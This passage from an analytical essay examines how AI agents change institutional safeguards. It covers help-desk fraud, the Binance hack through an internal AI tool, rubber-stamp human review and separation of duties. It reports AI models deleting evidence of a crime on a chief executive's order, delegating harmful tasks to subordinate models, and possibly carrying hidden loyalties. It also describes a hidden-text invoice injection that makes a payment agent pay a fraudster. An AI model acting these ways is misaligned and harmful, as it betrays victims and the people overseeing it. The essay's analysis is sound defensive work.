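However, a second factor on a phone protects an account only as well as the procedure for replacing a lost phone. People often lose their phones, so someone has to be able to reset the second factor. At many companies, a human help desk does this.

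### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Attackers have deceived human agents in much the same way. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had paid a contractor, Cognizant, for more than a decade to staff the help desk that Clorox employees called when they lost their passwords. According to a lawsuit that Clorox filed in July 2025, a hacker called the help desk on 11 August 2023 and posed as an employee. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to provide one.

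The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports that over several calls that day, the help desk reset the supposed employee's passwords, reset his two-factor login more than once and changed the phone number that received his codes. The hacker used this access to identify someone who worked in computer security, then called the help desk and got that person's login reset too. Clorox noticed the intrusion within three hours but had to shut down its systems and process orders by hand. The company put the damage at $380 million.

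Clorox's written rules required help desk agents to send callers to an identity-checking tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, agents were supposed to email the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the agent did none of this. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and called Clorox's own security inept. The transcripts are partial and come from one side in the dispute, but they are direct evidence of how readily a person gave out a password.

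A human agent might therefore not have protected Instagram's users. The agent who took the Clorox calls didn't follow his written procedure, at least in the transcripts. If the software had refused to reset a password until MyID confirmed the caller's identity, the agent's helpfulness would not have mattered. The same kind of hard-coded check would have protected Meta from its assistant.

Human agents would probably have limited the number of thefts, though. If each handled thirty cases a day, like the clerk in the benefits office, it would take about fifteen of them, doing nothing else, to give away 450 accounts a day. Some would have asked awkward questions, and one might have told a supervisor that an unusual number of callers had new email addresses. But limiting the number of thefts helps little when one account gives access to a whole company. A handful of calls caused Clorox more measurable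 damage than anyone has yet attributed to the Instagram thefts.

The slower, human service also harmed users. Locked-out users waited for weeks or gave up, and the abuse of Oops shows that employees with the power to reassign accounts can sell that power. An assistant that could explain the process and gather evidence within seconds, but not choose where the link goes, would have kept most of the benefit.

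### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history and attributes it to North Koreans.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets, the software that holds customers' currency, clicked on a malicious advertisement while looking for an AI coding tool and installed a doctored version of a common program. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. They then posed as a recruiter on a job site to approach a second engineer, and shared a social media account full of personal photographs to win his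 trust. In September, they gave him a programming exercise in a sham job interview, and code hidden in the exercise took over his computer.

North Korean workers have got jobs by deceiving employers in interviews. Here the hackers played the employer and deceived the applicant.

In October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them get into two more engineers' machines. They used one of these machines to drain the money. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the attack was new because the hackers had used the victim's AI, not because they had their own. He said the other methods, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and reused passwords, were conventional and didn't require an AI model. He believed this was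 the first large incident in which the public record raised the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

Segal's claim about novelty does not imply that AI caused the theft. The hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had months to work, so they might have reached the other two machines without the AI tool. Segal also lists "an over-broad deployment permission" among their methods. Such a permission allows its holder to install software more widely than the job requires, which would have been dangerous whether a person or an AI tool held it.

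The AI tool was a confused deputy only if it had access to machines that the second engineer could not enter. In that case, the hackers used its greater access, as Tymshare's customer used the compiler's. If the tool could do only what the engineer could do, the hackers had simply stolen his access.

Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, focused instead on how Binance approved transactions in an *AI & Law* column. Binance had said that the attack exploited a gap in this process and that no private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, had leaked. Lee compared this to opening a safe without the key. On that account, the approval system also resembles Hardy's compiler, because it had the power to move the money and did so for people who lacked that power.

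Lee concluded that a company has to check whether a user or agent is allowed to take an action, as well as who has logged in. He recommended separating permission to view records from permission to change them, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. He also wanted the system itself to restrict where an agent can send data, because instructing the model to ignore outsiders may fail.

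Neither Segal nor Lee suggests that Binance had replaced a person with an AI tool, so the theft is better evidence about excessive permissions than about the removal of human checks. Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a job interview was a trap has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting he was looking for another job. He suggested that companies promise not to punish anyone for such a report. He also advised people to run code from strangers on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary simulated computer). This costs nothing and would have kept the exercise off the engineer's real computer.

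### Who pays when an agent pays a fraudster

Customers are also starting to let AI agents control their money. Binance began letting agents trade on users' accounts in August 2026. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service had no built-in limit on losses and left users to cap the money in the part of the account that the agent controlled. Such a cap is a simple hard-coded check. An agent with access to $500 can lose no more than that, even if it judges badly or someone deceives it.

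Shopping agents face fraud as well. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, describes how fraudsters set up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after it closed. A scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its shopping answers. An agent with permission to buy may complete a purchase from such a site before a person has the chance to look at it and hesitate. The volume of agent activity is small so far, but the department store John Lewis said that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

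The commentary describes a hypothetical tiny business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything. Under British law, she has two possible routes to a refund.

The first covers payments that the customer did not authorise, which banks must refund promptly. But a customer can consent to payments in advance without approving each one, and the owner told the agent to pay invoices, so her bank can argue that she authorised this one. She can reply that she agreed to pay her supplier and never agreed to follow a stranger's hidden instructions. The answer may depend on how much discretion she gave the agent. Permission to pay existing suppliers using bank details she has verified is much narrower than permission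 to decide whom to pay, and the rules do not specify which a customer grants when she sets up an agent.

The second route is Britain's reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, which covers businesses as small as hers. But it applies when a fraudster sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software. The payment may therefore qualify under neither route if it counts as authorised and the scheme requires that a person was deceived.

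Who bears the loss also affects who has a reason to prevent the fraud. Suppose the business receives 2,000 invoices of £800 each. Twenty give new bank details, and one of those twenty is false. Telephoning the supplier, on a number the business already has, costs £5 in staff time. Calling about every invoice would cost £10,000 to prevent an £800 loss, while calling only when the bank details change would cost £100 and prevent the same loss. If the bank always refunds the loss, the owner saves £100 by skipping those twenty calls. If she bears the whole loss, she has a reason to make them, but her bank has less reason to warn her that an account is new or that the name on it doesn't match.

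Neither refund route makes the company that supplied the agent pay, although that company may be able to make hidden instructions less effective for every customer at once. The owner could sue the company, but she probably won't for £800. If regulators made banks pay for every mistake by an agent, banks might keep outside agents away from customers' accounts. Some banks are already wary of these agents. In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned of "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

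Lee, writing about South Korean law, thought that companies could not escape responsibility by blaming an AI system or its supplier. A company that hires an outside AI supplier to process personal data still has to supervise that supplier. He added that a successful attack does not automatically make the company liable, and that courts will ask whether its precautions matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse. In the false invoice case, an owner who limited her agent to verified bank details would be in a stronger position under that test than one who let it pay anybody. The limit would also make a court case much less likely, because the agent could not have paid the fraudster.

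## Human review in name only

A company could try to stop its AI agent from paying fraudsters by making the agent ask a person before each payment. Many institutions already work this way with older software, which proposes a decision for an employee to approve. The approval protects nobody unless the employee can recognise a bad case and turn it down. That takes five conditions:

- The reviewer has the information that would expose a mistake or a fraud, as well as the proposed decision.
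- She has enough time to use that information.
- She has the authority to stop the case, and it stays stopped until someone has dealt with her objection.
- She is independent of whoever prepared the case, so she doesn't have to take their word for the facts or fear their displeasure.
- She has a reason to care whether the decision is right, such as professional pride or the risk of losing her job over a bad approval.

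A review can comply with a rule without meeting any of these conditions. In a hypothetical benefits office, an officer must approve every refusal that the software proposes. Her screen shows the claimant's name and a risk score but not the claim, and she has 200 cases to clear in a morning. If she rejects a refusal, the software proposes it again the next day. Her manager chose the software and ranks his staff by how many cases they finish. An inspector who checks whether an officer approved every refusal will find an approval on every file.

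### Foreclosure papers signed unread

At the end of 2010, about 2.4 million American home loans were in foreclosure, the process by which a lender takes a home after the borrower stops paying. In many states, the lender must go to court and support its case with an affidavit, a written statement that an employee swears is true.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these statements for the lender GMAC Mortgage. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and that about 400 new requests arrived each day. Handling 400 documents in an eight-hour day would leave about 72 seconds for each. He estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but at five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Some were not affidavits and may have gone faster, but his estimate is still hard to reconcile with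 the daily volume.

Stephan said he always compared the borrower's name and the sums owed with the company's computer records. But he did not read the rest of the affidavit or look at the attachments, and he agreed that he didn't know whether anything else in it was true. He signed without a notary present, although a notary then certified the document. He had received three days of training for the job and believed he was following company policy.

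He was also not independent of the people who prepared the papers. Outside law firms drafted the affidavits and filled in the figures, and Stephan relied on them for accuracy. The lawyers then submitted his sworn statement to the court as evidence. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, collected similar testimony from other signers in 2010. A signer at OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document. Another, at Chase, said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

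Bank regulators then examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies that together handled more than two-thirds of American home loans. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) found that signers often had not personally checked the documents. The borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies had the papers they needed to foreclose. But a limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, because the borrower was protected by a law for military personnel, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had qualified for or was already keeping to a trial of easier loan terms.

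A check of the sums owed would not reveal any of those facts. Stephan testified that changes in a loan's terms would appear in the computer system he consulted, but he did not know whether the affidavits mentioned them. So he had access to some of the missing information, but his procedure gave him no reason to look for it.

The regulators had too few files to estimate how many families lost homes they should have kept, but their findings contradict the banks' claim that there were no wrongful foreclosures, for the industry as a whole. The findings also suggest that the unread signatures mostly let through ordinary errors. Mistakes in fees were not widespread, and the companies undercharged borrowers as often as they overcharged them, whereas deliberate exploitation would have produced errors that favored one side. However, anyone who can add a paper to the pile can still exploit a signer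 who doesn't read it.

### Insurance claims refused in batches

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on PXDX, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. Claims that didn't match went to the company's doctors for refusal. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to refuse 50 claims at once.

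At that average, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. The claims were typically a few hundred dollars each, and former executives said that a normal review could cost as much as the claim. Before PXDX, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many of these claims than to examine them. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it as a way to avoid paying for unnecessary or harmful care, and argued that lower costs benefit everyone.

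That is a reasonable case for letting software sort cheap claims, but it doesn't explain what the doctors added. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to former employees, the doctors signed the denials without opening the patient's file. They lacked the information and the time to disagree, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards that tracked how quickly they cleared cases.

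Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures, which former doctors said were counts of refusals. The Hospitalist reported that patients later sued, alleging that Cigna had broken California's insurance rules.

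No published figure shows how many of the refusals were wrong. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have proved one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor, who had the information and independence that Cigna's first reviewer lacked, read his medical record and decided the test had been necessary.

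The system could also let false claims through. Cigna said it automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes, which could leave it open to the "canned claims" Sparrow described. ProPublica did not report that anyone had tried this.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the state planned to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The penalty for fraud was four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

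The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases that nobody had appealed. The last row of the table applies the percentages to the totals.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
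| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed on review | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Many accounts, including a University of Michigan summary (2024), give an error rate of 93%. That figure came from an earlier, partial review by the state, which covered 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The investigators' findings of fraud were wrong 44% of the time, which is a terrible error rate even though it was about half the computer's. The difference does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Their cases may have been clearer, or more of the people involved may have answered the agency's letters.

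By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the investigators' cases and reversed 6,872. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of those reversals involved a single practice. Employers reported total wages for each quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $650 a week for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The agency would spread her $3,900 over all 13 weeks, at $300 a week, so she would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

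An investigator who applied this method correctly would confirm the false accusation. To catch the error, he needed the employer's week-by-week figures, which the agency said employers were often reluctant to supply. Human review did little good in these cases because the investigator worked from the same inadequate evidence as the computer.

In most of the findings the agency reversed across both groups, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to defraud anyone. Such a person might owe a repayment, but not a penalty of four times the amount.

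Michigan wrongly accused people, which is a different failure from leaving a gap that others can exploit. A swindler could not profit from having the agency accuse a stranger, because any penalty went to the state. The victims also weren't changing their behaviour to get past the system, so a more accurate system would have hurt fewer people.

People who are falsely accused also have good reason to complain, while successful thieves keep quiet. Even so, the agency used the computer alone to find people guilty for almost two years. Charette reports that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. In August 2015 it returned the decisions to trained staff, who were to contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information. It later began refunding $20.8 million, and in 2024 the University of Michigan reported a further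 settlement of $20 million.

### Why reviewers approve

Automation bias can weaken a review even when the reviewer has the facts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from an AI model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9%. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so knowing about its faults did not fully protect them. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

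Reviewers can also accept more errors when disagreeing takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's labels. Participants accepted more of the wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they reported. An institution may therefore get more bad approvals if employees must justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one click. Participants who were sceptical of AI also found more errors than those who liked it.

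Not all studies agree. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, and did not find that people generally trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But a reviewer may still defer too readily to both. There is less direct evidence on fraud examiners. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that they may rely too heavily on an AI system's risk score, and argues that agencies should test both the tool's accuracy and how examiners use it.

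People who supervise AI agents also approve most of what the agents propose. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, a user who approves 930 may have refused all ten or none. To find out, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many the user stopped.

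Experienced users often stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let a coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That can be sensible for programming, where people can usually undo a mistake, but it is a poor way to supervise payments to strangers.

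### Who benefits from a weak review

A weak review can do harm beyond the cases it misses. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do this well. The policies then make matters worse, because an agency can answer critics of a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it, even though that supervision doesn't make the system safe.

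Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its reviewers could correct the algorithm's mistakes. The public could then examine the proposal. Michigan could have given its investigators old cases with known weekly wages and counted how many innocent claimants they accused. This test might have exposed the averaging problem before the agency penalised anyone.

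In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the system and its owners by shifting blame to the nearest person, who had little power to prevent the failure. Elish drew on accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they did not understand.

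Stephan fits part of this description. He became the best-known person in the foreclosure scandal, although he had no say over his workload and believed he was following policy. But regulators also blamed the companies. They took formal action against all 14 they examined, and their report criticised the companies' staffing and controls as well as the people who signed. The blame is more likely to stay with the reviewer when nobody investigates the procedure she was following.

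A good reply to Green and Elish is that even a bad review leaves a record and gives people something to challenge. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who was defending a homeowner for free, noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath. The ABA Journal reports that this helped halt foreclosures in 23 states. Journalists worked out how fast Cigna's doctors were approving refusals by using an internal spreadsheet that listed the refusals beside each doctor's name. Computers can keep records too, but a lawyer can question a human reviewer under oath about what they read before signing.

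This protection depends on somebody using it. Only 4,955 (7%) of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings in Michigan's review period went through an appeal. The agency later reversed about 70% of the rest, so most of the people who didn't appeal had good grounds to. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of its PXDX refusals. Cox's client stood to lose a home and had a lawyer, whereas a patient with a $350 bill may find it easier to pay. A signature is therefore more useful as evidence when one person has a lot at stake than when an institution makes the same small mistake thousands of times.

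### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who may receive public benefits. The credit category exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

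The table compares the five conditions with the official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* and with its *Article 26*, which covers the organisations that use the systems.

| Condition | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Time | No explicit requirement, though reviewers must have "necessary support" |
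| Authority | Reviewers must be able to override the output or stop the system |
| Independence | Two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| A reason to care | No requirement |

The Act comes closest on authority. Its information requirement covers the AI system more than the case, so a reviewer could understand the software perfectly and still lack the weekly wage figures that would clear an innocent claimant. The Act also requires suppliers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but the experiment with trained doctors suggests that awareness is not enough. Some organisations may do even less than the Act requires. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

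A separate rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. An institution might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

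Britain has loosened its version of this rule. British law used to ban significant decisions made by software alone, with some exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An institution that makes such a decision must tell the person affected and let them give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

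The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) applies these safeguards only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". An institution therefore has a reason to describe a weak review as meaningful, because the person it refuses then loses the right to demand a better one. The Act doesn't define the phrase, although it requires institutions to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make rules about what counts. The data protection regulator began consulting on guidance in March 2026. It could ask institutions how long their reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, since companies such as Cigna already keep such records.

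## Staff who can refuse an order

Managers and employees can exploit an institution too, often more easily than outsiders, because the institution has already given them access. The usual protection is separation of duties, splitting a task so that no one can complete it alone. In an accounts office, one clerk might enter an invoice, another approve it, and a third compare the payments with the bank statement. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single decision, for example by requiring a second employee to confirm a large transfer.

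### The trader who ran his own back office

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after letting Nick Leeson, the head trader at its futures business in Singapore, also run the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. A separate back office can catch a trader who hides losses because it keeps its own record of what he bought and sold, but at Barings the people keeping that record worked for Leeson.

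Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, contains the finance minister's summary of the inquiry into the collapse of Barings. Leeson began hiding losses from unauthorised trades almost as soon as he took the post in 1992. The losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and came to £827 million after the collapse. During 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that he give up the back office, but Barings did not act on this. About three-quarters of the loss came after 1994.

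Splitting the jobs might not have been enough. An honest back-office manager could have reported the losses, but somebody in London would have had to act on the report. London sent Singapore the money that covered the losses without independently checking the requests. Managers in London seem to have believed they were lending it to clients, but did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million in collateral. Nobody at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994.

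### How subordinates limit their superiors

Separation of duties works better against a trader than against a chief executive, who can reassign the duties or replace anyone who objects. But the people at the top of an institution can't do everything themselves, so they usually need many others to help them commit a large wrong. Some of those others may refuse, delay or report it.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them on his side. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. If AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed only the dictator, he would not have to persuade anyone. The three also warn that an AI system might secretly serve someone other than its apparent owner, such as the head of the company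 that built it, or that a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself.

### An order to stop opponents' payments

Suppose the director of a benefits agency wants to stop paying 20,000 claimants who support the opposition. The agency has 2,000 caseworkers, so each would have to stop about ten payments. In a second version of the example, AI agents do the work of the caseworkers, lawyers and complaints staff, and follow any instruction the director gives.

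| Step | With 2,000 caseworkers | With AI agents that obey the director |
|---|---|---|
| List the opponents | Data staff may ask why they are comparing claimants with party records | The agents compile the list |
| Justify the order | A lawyer may refuse, or put her objection in writing | An agent drafts a justification |
| Stop the payments | Some caseworkers may refuse, delay or ask for a reason to put on file | The agents stop all 20,000 at once |
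| Answer complaints | Staff may notice who is complaining | The agents send each claimant a plausible reason |
| Keep the order secret | Any of 2,000 people may tell a journalist | Only the director and anyone who reads the agents' records know |
| Defend it in court | A judge can order the agency to pay | A judge can order the agency to pay |

Refusal is more effective at some steps than at others. If the data staff won't make the list, the director has nobody to target. If 30% of the caseworkers won't stop payments, 14,000 claimants still lose their money, and the director can give the remaining cases to someone else. A caseworker can do more by telling a journalist. If each of *n* people who know about the order has a probability *r* of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is one in a thousand, this chance is 86% for 2,000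 people and 0.5% for five.

Real employees may not decide independently, because they may all fear the same director or all support him. The director would also avoid telling 2,000 people if he could, and an engineer he trusted could write a short program, without using AI, that cancelled payments to a list of bank accounts. An agency that pays by computer may therefore have already lost much of the protection that comes from staff who can refuse. AI agents could remove more of it, because they could also write the legal justification and answer the complaints. The court would still offer protection, as long as it was independent and claimants could reach it.

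### How often people refuse

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025 at the US Social Security Administration, which had contracts with Maine that let parents register newborns for Social Security numbers at the hospital. In February the agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, asked staff about the contracts, days after Maine's governor publicly clashed with President Trump. According to emails quoted by the news site ArcaMax, staff warned Dudek that cancelling them would lead to improper payments and could enable identity theft. He told them to cancel anyway, writing that "no money will go from the public trust to a petulant child".

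The warning did not stop Dudek. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reports that the order took effect on 6 March and that he withdrew it the next day, after a public outcry and objections from Maine's governor and members of Congress. The Associated Press article *Social Security's acting leader faces calls to resign* describes the emails as showing political payback. Dudek first called the cancellation a mistake and denied any interest in retaliation. He later told ProPublica that he had worded the email knowing it would attract criticism. The staff's objection mattered mainly as evidence, because a member of Congress obtained the emails. An AI agent could also have written that warning and then carried out the order.

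Even an outright refusal may only delay an order. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals helped provoke a public reaction that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

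Many officials have obeyed wrongful orders. German civil servants and railway staff kept working while the Nazi government used their offices to rob and deport Jews. Forethought also notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader may therefore need only a few people to help and the rest to stand aside. History supports the claim that refusal sometimes prevents or exposes a serious wrong, but not that it does so reliably. The full effect of refusal is hard to measure, because nobody can count the orders that leaders held back expecting their staff to refuse.

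Staff can also be wrong to refuse an order. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber's view that an ideal civil servant carries out an order as if he agreed with it. This makes sense in a democracy, because voters elect the government but not its caseworkers. A caseworker with the discretion to resist an unlawful order can also use it to withhold a lawful payment from someone she dislikes.

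### Training AI agents to refuse

Current AI systems seem more obedient than people when asked to cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Developers may be able to train AI agents to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should serve their superiors only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because it would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. A human official may also fear being prosecuted or sued personally, but an AI agent does not. O'Keefe and colleagues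 acknowledge that legal immunity already weakens this deterrent for many officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly withholding medicine, causing the prisoner to lose his eyesight. Even if the state is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he would have nobody to sue. They would therefore bar AI agents from certain government roles unless someone had shown that the agents rigorously follow the law. They are sceptical of banning government AI altogether, because the public would miss out on better services and the government may need trusted AI to monitor other AI systems.

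*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested whether AI models would refuse a plainly criminal order. Each of 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to see the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

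Each model was run ten times, and messages were deleted in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models deleted them every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always complied, while its later GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help for the employee. This suggests that developers can make models refuse such orders. However, the test used a single invented scenario, the models may have recognised it as a test, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

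Eleven of the 16 models made the same choice in all ten runs. If the benefits agency runs 2,000 copies of one model, they may all refuse the director or all obey him. If they reliably refused, they would protect every claimant, which 2,000 caseworkers could hardly do. But the director, like an outside attacker, can reword his order until the model accepts it, and then every copy may comply.

He could also lie and say that the 20,000 claimants are suspected of fraud. Forethought warns that AI systems will usually know less about their situation than people do, which makes them easier to fool. In this case, though, a caseworker sees only ten names, while an agent that sees the whole list might notice that everyone on it supports the same party.

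Dividing work among several agents can also weaken refusals. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave six models harmful tasks and let each pass work to a subordinate model. Four refused outright much less often than when working alone. The GPT and Gemini models passed on a harmful instruction in only about 2% of tasks, yet their subordinates fully carried out 37% and 29% of the tasks. But two models kept refusing and stopped most harmful requests before they reached the subordinate. Human organisations have a similar weakness, since an employee who sees only a harmless part of a plan has no reason to object.

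### Who can change the instructions

Training an agent to follow the law protects claimants only as long as nobody replaces the agent or undoes its training. At the benefits agency, the supplier could retrain the model, or an engineer could edit the instructions it reads before each task. The director might then need help from two or three people instead of hundreds.

One advantage of software over human staff is that it can record every instruction and who gave it, whereas a manager can give a person a hint that leaves no record. If the system copies these records to an auditor outside the agency, the director cannot quietly delete them, but somebody still has to read them. Barings' London office had some information about the account in which Leeson hid his losses, but nobody at the bank analysed it.

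Forethought recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. This is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. Comparing fingerprints would expose later tampering, but it wouldn't detect a model trained from the start to favour the director. It also wouldn't reveal a change to the written instructions unless they had their own fingerprint. To find hidden loyalties, Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model, its training data and ideally its training code.

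It also recommends dividing a model's development among several teams and having more than one person review the code. This extends separation of duties to the people who build and maintain the agents. A powerful leader could try to abolish these safeguards, but Forethought hopes leaders will accept limits because they don't know who will hold power after them. It notes that George Washington and most of the presidents who followed him chose not to seek a third term.

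### When a state needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for skilled workers, for example, gave states a reason to pay for schools. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and its profits supplied most of the taxes, other governments might come to behave the same way, even without anyone plotting to seize power.

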